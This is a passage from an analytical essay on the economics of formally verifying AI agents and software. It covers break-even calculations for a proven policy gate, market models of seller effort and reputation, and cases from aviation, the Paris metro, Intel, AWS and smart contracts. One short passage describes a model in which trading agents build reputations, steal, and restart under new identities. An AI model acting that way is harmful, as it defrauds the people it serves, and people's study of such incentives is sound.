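De Moura also addresses the problem of specifications by proposing that a slow, simple program that is obviously correct serve as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI write the simple version together, then the AI writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. For a refund rule, the simple version might add up every past refund on an order each time someone requests another, while the fast version keeps a running total.

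The essay's main evidence is another version of zlib, which Claude rewrote in Lean with minimal human guidance. The rewrite passed the library's existing tests, and Claude proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a later blog post, describes how running a fuzzer on a verified zlib exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it did not cover the runtime.

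Optimists about cost have been right, and sooner than most people expected. When de Moura wrote in February 2026, the zlib proof was a surprise. By November there were proofs for 123 libraries and for Signal. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) finds it hard to deny that verification has gone mainstream and become more economically valuable. He also warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that systems described that way still have bugs. None of this is much evidence of demand, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose what to verify in these projects, and no customer had to decide that the result was worth its price.

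Kleppmann describes a saving on code review, but a company that deploys a refund agent mostly pays people to review the agent's actions. An employee who approves each refund may be checking that the amount is within the price paid, and a proof can replace that check completely. The employee may also be judging whether the customer's story makes sense, and a proof cannot replace that judgement. The saving is therefore large only where approval has become a routine comparison of numbers.

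### Why most sales calls at Galois led nowhere

Mike Dodds has been on many sales calls for Galois, which does formal-methods research for industry. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* is his account of those calls and grew out of a talk in late 2024. The potential clients were already interested enough to talk, but in most cases Galois still could not find a project that would help them.

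Dodds attributes this to clients' mostly sensible judgment of costs and benefits, not to ignorance or conservatism. Each client had a break-even point below which a project was not worth doing. Research money had paid for the famous successes, including seL4, so they showed that verification was possible but not that clients would pay for it themselves.

One obstacle was that a proof is worth little until its main theorem is done. When a client asked Galois what it could get for a given sum in a given number of months, the answer was often just a set of definitions. Galois would then suggest four times the time and eight times the money, and the client usually did not call back. Costs were also hard to predict. For a cryptographic library at AWS, Galois proved the same result for a few fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two proofs looked almost identical, but the second took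 nearly as much work as the first.

Dodds says of clients that "No one cares about correctness". He explains that developers fix bugs but have "priced in" the ones that remain. They are happy with their existing process, so further correctness is worth roughly nothing to them and any cost for a tool is too high. This was true even of companies that make aircraft or vehicles. A manager at one maker of high-assurance systems did not want better reliability or security because the company neither won nor lost sales on them.

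The same manager did care about compliance testing. The company could not sell its product without millions of tests, which its engineers had to write by hand. This work slowed releases and made the jobs hard to fill, so a method that reduced it would have been worth a lot of money. The company was already paying heavily for evidence of correctness, but only for the evidence it needed to sell the product.

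Even clients who wanted better software often had something cheaper to do first. Code review and ordinary tests cost little and catch many bugs, and many projects don't do enough of either. Dodds describes finding that a client had no test suite, and being unable to say that a proof was the best use of the money. If everyone exhausts the cheap methods first, only rich and very cautious organisations will buy verification, and only for a few critical components.

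### Which of these reasons survive cheap proofs

Galois itself has become more optimistic. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest part of verification, making the process faster, cheaper and easier for non-experts. That addresses the timing problem fairly well. A client who gets 16 bug fixes from a few prompts sees value on the first day. If a small change to the theorem doubles the work, a machine does most of the extra work. Clients still have to understand what they are buying, including the caveats.

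AI also lowers the cost of tests and code review, so the case for proofs depends on whether they find bugs that these cheaper methods miss. There is now some evidence that they do. The libraries in the Anthropic study had already been fuzzed and still had hundreds of bugs. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports a more direct comparison, from a team verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain. The team's proof work turned up bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting. This is one project, described by the people who did the proofs, and newer models may find more bugs. But an overlooked bug does the most damage in blockchain code and widely used libraries, so proofs will probably be worth their cost there first.

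Falling costs won't persuade a buyer who puts no value on correctness, since even a free proof would cost more than it was worth to them if it took an engineer an afternoon to install. A rise in the cost of bugs could persuade them. Anthropic argues that this rise has begun, because AI can now easily find and exploit flaws that used to take an expert to discover. A company that estimated the cost of its bugs when attacks were rare is therefore relying on an outdated figure. The argument is persuasive for software that attackers can reach, which includes any agent that reads messages from strangers. It has little force for mistakes an agent makes without being attacked, such as refunding the wrong order, because these cost the same as before.

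Compliance requirements could make a proof more or less worth buying. De Moura's forecast that certification will take weeks instead of years depends on authorities accepting a proof in place of the tests they now require. Dodds points out that certification rules often demand particular kinds of testing. Until the rules change, the manager who was overwhelmed by compliance tests would have to run all of them and pay for the proof as well.

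### A break-even calculation

In an example with invented figures, a company has an agent that takes 200,000 actions a year. A verified policy gate would cost $40,000 a year, nearly all of it for people to write, check and update the rules, and would block legitimate work worth another $4,000. It would prevent 80% of the losses from the agent's errors. The other 20% come from errors that no rule covers.

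Let n be the number of errors a year without the gate, L the loss from each, e the share of losses the gate prevents and s the share of those losses that falls on the buyer. Let R be any saving on human review, C the yearly cost of the gate and B the value of the work it blocks. The gate is worth buying if

s × e × n × L + R > C + B

The right-hand side is $44,000 throughout.

| Situation | Buyer's loss without the gate | Loss prevented | Review saved | Net result |
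|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 errors of $150 | $15,000 | $12,000 | none | −$32,000 |
| 10 errors of $50,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | none | +$356,000 |
| 10 errors of $50,000, buyer bears a tenth | $50,000 | $40,000 | none | −$4,000 |
| 100 errors of $150, gate replaces review at $0.50 an action | $15,000 | $12,000 | $100,000 | +$68,000 |

Without any saving on review, the gate breaks even when the buyer's losses average 27.5 cents an action. The first company, something like a shop with small orders, loses 7.5 cents an action, while the second, which might pay suppliers' invoices, loses $2.50. The shop makes ten times as many errors but has much less reason to buy.

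In the third row, the agent does the same damage as in the second, but nine-tenths of the loss falls on others, such as customers whose money was misdirected. The proof would still save $400,000 in total and cost $44,000. The buyer would sensibly decline it, because only $40,000 of the savings would be theirs. The buyer's share of a loss depends on contracts, insurance and the law, so two companies with identical agents can make opposite decisions about buying a proof.

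The last row shows the optimists' case, but the $100,000 counts as a saving from the gate only if the company would have a reason to keep the reviewers without it. Otherwise, a company spending $100,000 a year on reviewers to avoid $15,000 of errors could save that money by ending the reviews, with no need for a proof. One reason to keep them might be an auditor who insists on a check of every payment but would accept the gate as that check. The reviewers may also be preventing many more errors than the 100 that remain, in which case the gate has to catch those too, or the losses will return when the reviewers leave. The gate may not need to replace all the reviewers, since it breaks even once it saves $32,000 of review. That means taking over about a third of the approvals, presumably the routine ones.

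The table also attributes the gate's entire effect to the proof. A company could instead buy an ordinary gate that is well tested but has no proof. Suppose that gate costs $25,000 a year, blocks the same amount of work and prevents 76% of losses. In the second row, the verified gate then prevents $20,000 more in losses and costs $15,000 more, so the proof is worth $5,000 to the buyer, not $356,000. In the first row, the verified gate prevents only $600 more in losses. If the ordinary gate prevented 78% of losses, the proof would cost more than it saved in both rows.

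A seller of verified agents has to win this second comparison, which is much harder. LeanGuard's main test compared a verified gate with no gate, so it can't settle the matter. The seller's best argument is that a flaw in a tested gate may cause no losses for years, until an attacker finds it and exploits it a thousand times in one night. An average of four percentage points describes that risk poorly, and a company that could go bankrupt from one such night may reasonably pay more than the average loss to rule it out.

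### What buyers don't know about their own losses

Buyers know some of these inputs well. The fees are on a price list, payroll records show what reviewers cost, and a consultant will quote for writing the rules. A buyer can learn others by running the gate for a month without letting it block anything and having someone read the log. This will show how often the agent breaks a rule and how often the gate would have blocked legitimate work.

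A month's trial is too short to show how often rare, expensive errors occur, and the second row of the table depends on that frequency. Suppose the agent has worked for a year, taking 200,000 actions, without a single $50,000 error. If each action has a probability p of causing one, the chance of a clean year is (1 − p)^200,000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3 in 200,000. A clean year is therefore compatible with a true average of almost three such errors a year, which would make the gate worth about $120,000. It is also compatible with an average of zero, in which case the gate would be worth nothing. Ten clean years would narrow the range enough to rule out the purchase, but the company will have changed the model, the tools and the rules many times before then.

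The 80% is no easier to estimate. It depends on which errors the agent will make next year and whether anyone has written a rule against them. Buyers often can't say what share of a large loss they would bear until one has happened and any legal dispute over it is resolved.

Sellers can learn how often errors occur more easily than buyers can. A seller with a hundred such customers sees 20 million actions a year, enough to observe errors that each customer encounters once a decade or never. But the seller would also profit from a high estimate, and a buyer with one year of error-free records cannot check it.

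## Testing whether competition alone would reward verified agents

A seller who knows more than its customers about an agent's errors could use that knowledge to build a safer agent or just to sell the existing one more persuasively. Competition favours the safer agent only if customers can tell that it is safer, or can punish a seller who turns out to have been careless.

### Paying a seller to stay honest

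Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market that relies on punishment. Sellers buy answers from the maker of a language model, check them and resell them to users. Users can see the price and which model the seller uses, but not how much effort goes into checking. Effort makes errors rarer:

h = h₀ × exp(−βe)

Here h is the error rate, h₀ is the error rate without any checking, e is effort, and β measures how strongly effort reduces errors. In the paper's example, h₀ is 0.20 and β is 0.7, so effort of 1 cuts the error rate from 0.20 to about 0.10. That effort costs the seller 0.125 per answer. In the same units, a correct answer is worth 1 to a user with little at stake and 3 to a user with a lot at stake, and a wrong answer costs them 1.5 and 10 respectively.

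Users notice every error and leave after the first one. A seller who skips a check saves 0.125 today but adds about ten percentage points to the chance of losing the customer. Skipping therefore pays unless the customer's future business is worth at least 1.31 to the seller, and it can be worth that much only if the seller makes a profit on each answer. The lowest price at which a seller will really do the checking is

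p = k + c(e) × (1 + R), where R = [1 − δ(1 − h)] / [δ(h₀ − h)]

The model maker's fee, k, is 0.05, and c(e) is the cost of checking. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a profit in the next period counts for 5% less than the same profit now. At effort 1, R is about 1.51 and the price is 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.19, or about 0.36. The 0.19 is rent, a profit beyond the seller's costs, and it makes up over half the price. Competition can't remove it because a seller who charged less would earn more by skipping the checks, so users would have no reason to believe that seller's promises.

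If sales are one-off, sellers have no future business to lose, so none of them checks anything. With repeat business, sellers put in more effort as the share of high-stakes users rises, so Iyidogan and Ozkes expect more checking and higher prices in fields such as law and medicine. Some of the extra money goes to model makers. In the example, once high-stakes users exceed about 26% of the market, sellers switch to a model that costs 0.30 per answer and has an unchecked error rate of 0.13.

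The paper misstates the error rate in its example. It says the rate is below 0.02 when effort levels off at about 1.97, but its own formula gives 0.05 for the cheaper model and 0.033 for the better one. Getting below 0.02 would take effort of about 3.3 for the cheaper model and 2.7 for the better one. The mistake doesn't affect the two main results, but it makes competition look more effective than it is in the example, where at least one answer in 30 is still wrong.

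### If buyers could see the checking

Iyidogan and Ozkes don't discuss proofs, so this is an inference from their model. If a proof let buyers confirm the seller's effort before they paid, the seller could no longer skip the work unnoticed, and buyers would not need to pay rent to prevent it. Competition could then push the price down to cost, which is 0.175 at effort 1. One-off sales could include checking too.

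| What the buyer gets | Price per answer | Net value, low stakes | Net value, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Hidden checking, sustained by rent | 0.36 | 0.39 | 1.35 |
| Visible checking | 0.175 | 0.58 | 1.53 |

Per answer, low-stakes users are best off with visible checking, less well off with no checking, and worst off with checking sold at a premium above its cost. Proofs might therefore spread to buyers who would never pay extra for a trusted name.

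This is less attractive for sellers, because a verified agent in this market costs less than an equally careful agent from a trusted seller, and the trusted seller's rent disappears. Established firms would therefore have a reason to keep proofs out, while newcomers without a reputation could gain the most from them.

The newcomer would still have to recover its costs. In the model, checking costs the same for every answer, but most of the cost of a proof comes before the first sale. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper on the economics of computer security, points out that pure price competition in software drives revenue towards the cost of making one more copy, which is almost nothing. A seller earning that little could not recover the cost of a specification. Competition also would not remove the rent completely, because a proof covers only the stated property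 and buyers would still have to trust the seller about everything else.

### Errors that customers miss or forgive

A shop may not discover a double refund until it does its annual accounts, if ever. To extend the price formula to such cases, suppose only one error in ten makes the customer leave, either because customers miss the other nine or because they notice and stay anyway. The rent needed to sustain effort 1 then rises from 0.19 to 0.78, and the price rises to 0.95. A low-stakes user won't buy at that price, because a checked answer is worth only 0.75 to them. The price with visible checking stays at 0.175. Proof therefore has its greatest advantage over reputation where errors stay hidden, but buyers who never see an error may not think they need proof.

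Customers can also stay with a seller after an error they can't miss. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, caused a global computer outage. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company's gross retention, the share of existing business it keeps, was still over 97% in the next full quarter, down less than half a percentage point. CrowdStrike (2025) again reported 97% in its results for the year to January. The company offered steep discounts and credits to keep customers, and many later bought more (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Some customers may have stayed because they were tied to contracts or found the software hard to replace, so high retention doesn't prove they were satisfied. But a seller that can make a very public error and lose very little of its existing business has less reason to fear the threat that the model depends on.

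A seller can also escape punishment by changing its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that can abandon one identity and start again under another. A good reputation attracts business, which makes honesty more valuable but also lets the agent steal more at once. If a new identity is cheap and its reputation quick to rebuild, theft can pay better than honesty. The paper mainly applies the model to agents that trade on blockchains, where anyone can register without giving a real name. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct reduces the temptation to steal, but makes it more expensive to operate honestly. A company like AWS can't change its identity so easily, so the problem mostly concerns small and anonymous sellers.

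Repeat business helps sustain trade in simulations. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played expert sellers and customers who could not judge which service they needed. One-off trade broke down when sellers were not liable for bad service. When the same models dealt with each other repeatedly, sellers cut prices and customers came back. But sellers still had hidden incentives to provide the wrong service, and private reputations had only small positive effects. Repeat custom was therefore not good evidence that customers were getting what they needed.

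The buyers who most need proof may not be the first to get it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts that verification will come first to relationships with frequent or high-value transactions. That is plausible, because a large fixed cost is easier to justify when it covers many transactions. But reputation also works best when the parties deal with each other often. One-off buyers don't have that protection, and none of them buys enough to cover the cost of a proof.

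### When automation gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that competition will make the problem worse. They use "verification" for any human check of an AI's work, and compare its cost with the cost of automating the same task:

Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to check = w × t / S

In the first formula, i is the difficulty of the task and K combines the available computing power with the knowledge AI can draw on. In the second, w is the expert's wage, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. That time is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for an investment. Doubling K three times cuts the cost of automating a task from $8 to $1 but doesn't change the cost of a $5 check.

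More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Checking may even become more expensive, because AI is taking over the routine work that gives people experience. A firm has little reason to leave such tasks to people if others bear the harm. In Catalini and colleagues' model, each firm chooses the checking budget that minimises its spending on checks plus the share of the expected harm it has to pay for. As that share approaches zero, so does the budget, and deploying unchecked agents becomes rational. A firm that pays for checks also produces tools and knowledge that its competitors can use for free. Buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so careful sellers lose out through adverse selection, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

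The paper doesn't measure these costs, and it sketches the argument about competition without fully formalizing it. Its main weakness as a forecast about verified agents is that checking doesn't always have to take human time. A proof checker uses computing power, so the cost of a check can fall along with the cost of automation.

Catalini and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut, using AI to check AI. Two models with similar training may share blind spots, so the second misses the first one's mistakes. More work then passes its checks while undetected errors increase.

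A proof checker does not have this problem, because it has no training data and so can't have learned the same errors as a language model. The paper includes mathematical proofs among its examples of "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it.

The warning does apply to the specification. Yu and colleagues' compiler got a telecom rule backwards even after a majority vote among readings by the same model. If one model writes the program, the specification and the plain-English summary that the buyer reads, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, and the proof will still be valid.

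Companies that plan to sell proofs could also find that the price of proving common properties falls towards the cost of computing. Catalini and colleagues expect this for any check that can be reduced to a measurable test, which they class as routine work rather than verification. The judgement that a specification captures what the customer means would remain scarce, as would the willingness to compensate the customer if it doesn't.

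### Losses that fall on other people

Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users may happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but hardly any would spend $1 to stop those machines being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The attacks do a lot of damage, but it falls on third parties rather than on the users who could prevent it.

In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. British banks also had competitors, but competition did not make them careful while their customers were paying for the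 mistakes.

An agent's errors may harm its owner, its owner's customers or strangers. A shop loses its own money when its agent refunds too much. If the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the shop may avoid the loss at first, but the customer can complain and leave. If an attacker takes over the agent and uses it to send fraudulent emails to strangers, they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never customers. The shop would gain little from a proof that the agent emails only its own customers, although the strangers would gain a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

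Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the best case for competition. In this model, several firms build products on one company's language model, and each pays for its own accidents through fines or a damaged reputation. A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. This gives each firm a stronger incentive to invest in safety than it would have if the firms were maximising their joint profit. From Tsoy's formulas, the incentive is stronger by a factor of

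(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. That is still slightly too little once customers' gains are counted, because the incentive would have to be about 7% stronger to produce the best result for firms and customers together. If the products are more alike, competing firms can invest more than even that standard requires.

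The result depends on the firms paying for their accidents. If they pay nothing, the formula for their investment gives zero however many rivals they have, because competition can only multiply an existing incentive. Tsoy's main analysis also excludes catastrophic risks and direct harm to consumers, so it fits agents whose failures embarrass their owners better than agents that harm strangers.

Tsoy finds that the company supplying the language model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The firms would gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so no such deal results. A cloud company that sells a policy gate is in a similar position, since one proof would cover thousands of customers and each would pay little or nothing more for the gate. But in Tsoy's economic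 model, the supplier's return on safety also grows with the number of firms it serves, and it can become large enough that those firms don't need to invest themselves.

### Speed to market

Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, and customers find them hard to leave. Anderson argues that it is therefore rational for vendors to release early and fix problems later, or, as he puts it, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Adding security early can also put off the outside developers a new platform needs, because it makes their work harder. A strict policy gate could put developers off an agent platform in the same way if it blocks half of what they try to build.

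Suppose one company releases an agent after three months, and a rival takes six because it also writes a specification and proves that the agent meets it. By the time the rival releases its agent, customers have connected the first one to their order systems and trained their staff to use it. They may want the rival's agent to behave the same way, even where nobody can prove that behavior safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on AI developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

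This objection has weakened as proofs have become easier to produce, because the rival's delay shrinks to roughly the time needed to write and agree on the specification. A proof about the policy gate can even save time later. LeanGuard's guarantee holds however badly the language model behaves, so a seller could switch to a new model on the day of its release without redoing the proof, while a competitor who relies on tests of the whole agent would have to rerun them.

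### Products that look alike

In theory, sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will do so without being asked. Suppose three agents make errors that cost their owners $1, $5 and $9 per thousand actions. If no seller discloses its agent's figure, buyers expect the average, $5. The seller of the best agent therefore benefits from disclosing the $1 figure. Buyers then expect the other two agents' errors to cost $7 on average, so the second seller discloses too, and buyers can infer that the third agent's figure is $9.

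In practice this often fails. The research that Erlei and colleagues review shows sellers publishing favourable results, burying bad ones and making products harder to compare. Buyers also learn little from a seller's silence when most sellers are silent. Staufer and colleagues found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of 30 products, so a buyer can't conclude much about the other 26 from their lack of one.

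Proofs make sellers' claims credible, but buyers may still be unable to compare them, since one seller might prove a limit on refunds and another only that the agent logs every action. Anderson describes a similar weakness in security evaluations that vendors pay for, where the vendor looks for the most lenient evaluator. A vendor of verified agents can choose a specification that is easy to meet, even though it can't find a lenient proof checker.

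Erlei and colleagues also cite research on restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades improved practices and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Those grades put every restaurant on the same scale. To make agents comparable in this way, sellers would have to prove the same property, stated in the same way. A seller whose agent lacks that property has no reason to agree to such a standard, so buyers would have to demand it.

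### What large buyers can demand

A large buyer can ask questions that a small shop can't, and its business is worth enough for sellers to answer them. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), JPMorganChase's head of information security says fierce competition leads companies to rush out software without adequate security. The letter asks suppliers for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" in place of annual compliance checks, and urges other customers to reject insecure ways of connecting outside services to their systems. Over the previous three years, incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut off some suppliers and spend heavily to limit the damage.

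If one such customer persuaded a seller to prove a property of its policy gate, the seller's other customers would probably get the same gate. A small shop could then have a guarantee it would never have paid for, and the fixed cost would be much easier to recover.

But even a bank of this size has limited power. Opet writes that software is often available only as an online service, which leaves customers dependent on a few large suppliers. Opet also doesn't ask for mathematical proof. The remedies in the letter include running the software on the customer's own systems and confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. A supplier could meet much of the demand for evidence with good monitoring and detailed logs, and would probably try that before paying for a proof.

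## Learning from markets where buyers pay for proof

A bank that wants evidence from its software suppliers can usually settle for logs and monitoring. A few other buyers paid for mathematical proofs, some of them in the 1990s, when proofs cost far more than they do now. They include aircraft makers, a metro operator, chip makers, a cloud company and people who run financial programs on blockchains. Some of them bought proofs for reasons other than getting correct software.

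### Aircraft software

An airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation authority certifies it. To get its software approved, manufacturers follow DO-178, a standard that requires them to show that each program meets its requirements in normal and abnormal conditions. For years they did this through extensive testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work.

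Airbus has been introducing proof tools into its verification work since 2001, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. One use was to replace unit tests, which check one small function at a time. To test a function, an engineer picks some inputs, works out what the outputs should be and runs the code. For what Airbus calls a unit proof, the engineer instead writes a contract in logic that states what must be true of the outputs if the inputs meet certain conditions. A tool then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract for every possible input. Airbus used unit proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

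The standard in force at the time, DO-178B, allowed proof to supplement tests but did not clearly allow it to replace them, so Airbus had to get the authorities' agreement. In late 2011, DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, changed this by letting a proof count in place of certain tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the drafting, lists Airbus's experience among the likely reasons the committee took up the subject in 2005, along with growing discomfort with the limits of testing as aircraft software became more complex.

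A manufacturer must do some extra work to earn this credit. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, but that measure doesn't apply to a proof, so DO-333 requires other checks instead. The manufacturer must justify every assumption behind the proof and show that the requirements specify an output for every input. It must also rule out unintended links between inputs and outputs, and look for code that serves no requirement. Human reviewers still do most of the search for such code. Airbus also kept its integration tests, which run the assembled software and cover timing and hardware.

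Even so, Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They say that engineers at Dassault, which makes business jets, for example, used to spend about a month on each software release checking by hand that abnormal inputs could do no harm. Setting up a proof also took about a month, so Dassault gained nothing on the first release. But engineers could rerun the proof on later versions with little work, which saved about a month each time.

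Airbus later set a much larger target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts verification at about 70% of the cost of developing the company's avionics software. With two medium-sized projects under way, Airbus's engineers had no definite measurements yet but were confident of a 50% gain. The promised improvement was in cost, with safety maintained at its existing level.

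Airlines had little involvement in any of this. An airline needs a certified aircraft, and a certificate based partly on proofs lets it fly the same routes as one based on tests. It also can't buy a version of the same aircraft model backed by more proofs.

Moy and Ledinot consider the requirements, not the code, the usual source of errors in service, and the proofs don't cover requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software was working as specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would have been valid, but the specification let the software act on the reading of a single sensor.

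### Driverless metros

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, itself insisted on proof as a customer. In the 1980s, track trials of SACEM, the first computerised train-control system on its network, revealed unsafe behaviour after the usual tests were complete. According to *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019), experts then modelled the program mathematically and found more than ten unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the system entered service in 1989.

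RATP's next project was line 14, which opened in 1998. The operator needed to carry more passengers, and bigger trains or new infrastructure would have been very expensive, so it decided to run driverless trains closer together. Lecomte (2009) explains in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that no existing technique seemed mature enough for the software. RATP therefore spent several million euros turning one supplier's in-house tool into a commercial product called Atelier B, and in 1995 it required the line's supplier, Matra, to use it.

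Atelier B supports the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract mathematical model of what the software must do. They add detail in stages, proving that each version agrees with the previous one, until a tool can translate the model into ordinary code. For line 14, 110,000 lines of B produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Lecomte reports that nobody found a bug after the proofs were finished, either in testing or in operation, and that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2009. When a qualified tool does the translation, the proof also makes unit tests unnecessary.

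Buying a train this way was expensive. RATP ended up with about as many people checking the process and its documents as the supplier had engineers writing software. They also had to check the prover, partly by building a second one to validate its mathematical rules. Later projects could reuse this work. By 2009 Siemens and Alstom, which together had 80% of the world metro market, were using B for most of their safety-critical software, and Siemens had brought the cost of that software close to that of software with no safety role.

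When RATP began renewing its other lines in the early 2000s, only those two suppliers used B, and European procurement rules required fair competition. According to Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, RATP could no longer formally require B, so its tenders asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity". Blanc and Ordioni add that RATP had to drop even this clause.

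The 2001 rail software standard, EN 50128, highly recommended formal methods for the two highest safety levels but also accepted a process that relied entirely on testing. A supplier could therefore win a contract without proving its software correct, and several used methods that didn't amount to proof.

So RATP paid for the proofs itself. It gave two suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales, a tool that could verify software they had developed in their usual way. From 2010, its own safety assessors also ran proofs on the software that suppliers delivered. Bonvoisin reports that each time, they found unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed. A first proof cost about as much as conventional checking, but later changes were much cheaper to check. Replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%. These are RATP's own figures, but it had little to gain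 by exaggerating the method's benefits, since it was paying for the work and was responsible for the passengers.

Proof did not prevent wrong specifications here either. Lecomte mentions a metro autopilot that could not stop a train at a platform because of a specification error. RATP has since commissioned proofs about the whole system. CLEARSY (2021), the company behind Atelier B, describes a contract to prove the safety of the train control on lines 3 and 5.

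### Processors

Intel's Pentium chip, released in 1993, divided some numbers incorrectly because a few entries were missing from the table it used to look up intermediate values. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, made the error public in autumn 1994.

Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. The public was furious, and in December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. Intel then offered a replacement to anyone who asked and took a $475 million charge.

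Pentium owners behaved very differently from CrowdStrike's customers, nearly all of whom stayed after the 2024 outage. But Pentium owners could punish Intel without leaving it, by sending the chip back. Intel could not repair the division circuit with a software update, so it had to replace every returned chip. The error did little damage to the chips' owners, and nearly all the loss fell on Intel, which could have prevented it.

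Chip makers began using proofs without customers asking for them. In 1995 Intel's rival AMD commissioned a proof that the division routine of its forthcoming processor was correct. Intel made proof a regular part of checking arithmetic, at first in addition to simulation, in which engineers run a software model of the chip on many test inputs. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that for the Core i7, released in 2008, proof became the main way of checking the part of the chip that executes instructions and replaced the usual simulation campaign for that part. The work took about twenty person-years.

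At $1,000 a day and 220 working days a year, twenty person-years cost $4.4 million, less than 1% of the charge Intel took in 1994. The extra cost was even smaller because the proof replaced simulation that Intel would otherwise have paid for. At that cost, the decision was easy. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes formal verification tools as routine in hardware development.

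### Cloud services

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses formal methods for several purposes. In 2011 its engineers began modeling their designs in a language called TLA+, and a tool can search these models for sequences of events that lead to an error. This checks the design, not the finished code, and the search usually covers a limited version of the system. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, connect the work to requirements in AWS's contractual obligations. Customers therefore played a part, but they had bought a promise about the service, and AWS chose how to keep it.

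For cryptography, AWS went as far as proofs about the code. Galois proved that parts of AWS's cryptographic libraries carry out the published algorithms correctly and are free of certain memory errors. The work was unusually small for the number of users it served. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) reports that two widely used algorithms took experienced engineers about nine person-months, and that the software Galois has verified protects the data of hundreds of millions of people. At the same $1,000 a day, nine person-months cost about $180,000, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of 100 million users.

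The engineering teams often wanted speed as well. Cryptographic code runs billions of times, so engineers keep rewriting it to make it faster, and every rewrite may introduce a bug. The proofs run automatically whenever someone changes the code, and when Dodds wrote, one set had been doing so for more than four years, through hundreds of changes. A team that trusts the proof can release a faster version without another round of manual checks. However, a proof usually has to finish in under an hour, and engineers are likely to switch off one that blocks a release for no good reason. Dodds was describing Galois's experience, not speaking for its clients.

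AWS also proves things about its customers' access rules. A tool called Zelkova translates the rules for, say, a storage folder into logic and determines whether they let a stranger read it, much as Cedar's analysis does for an agent's policy gate. Customers use Zelkova through ordinary AWS features, such as a warning that a folder is open to the public. Some of these features are free, and others cost a fraction of a cent.

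This is some evidence of demand, but not evidence that customers choose AWS for its proofs. Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, was an early outside user of Zelkova, and AWS has publicised such customers. A security team at a large financial firm may well have counted the tool in AWS's favour. But customers choose a cloud provider for many reasons, and AWS bundles the proofs with storage, computing and discounts. Nobody has published figures that separate the effect of the proofs from that of the rest.

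### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Anyone, including thieves, can read the code. A theft takes effect within seconds, and usually no bank or court can reverse it.

The market for checking these programs grew quickly after June 2016, when an attacker drained ether worth more than $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's contract sent a customer's money before reducing the customer's balance, so the attacker's program could request another payment before the first had finished. This flaw resembled the shop's problem with the second $60, except that the attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary. Users of the Ethereum blockchain agreed to rewrite the record and return the money, but they have not done so for later thefts.

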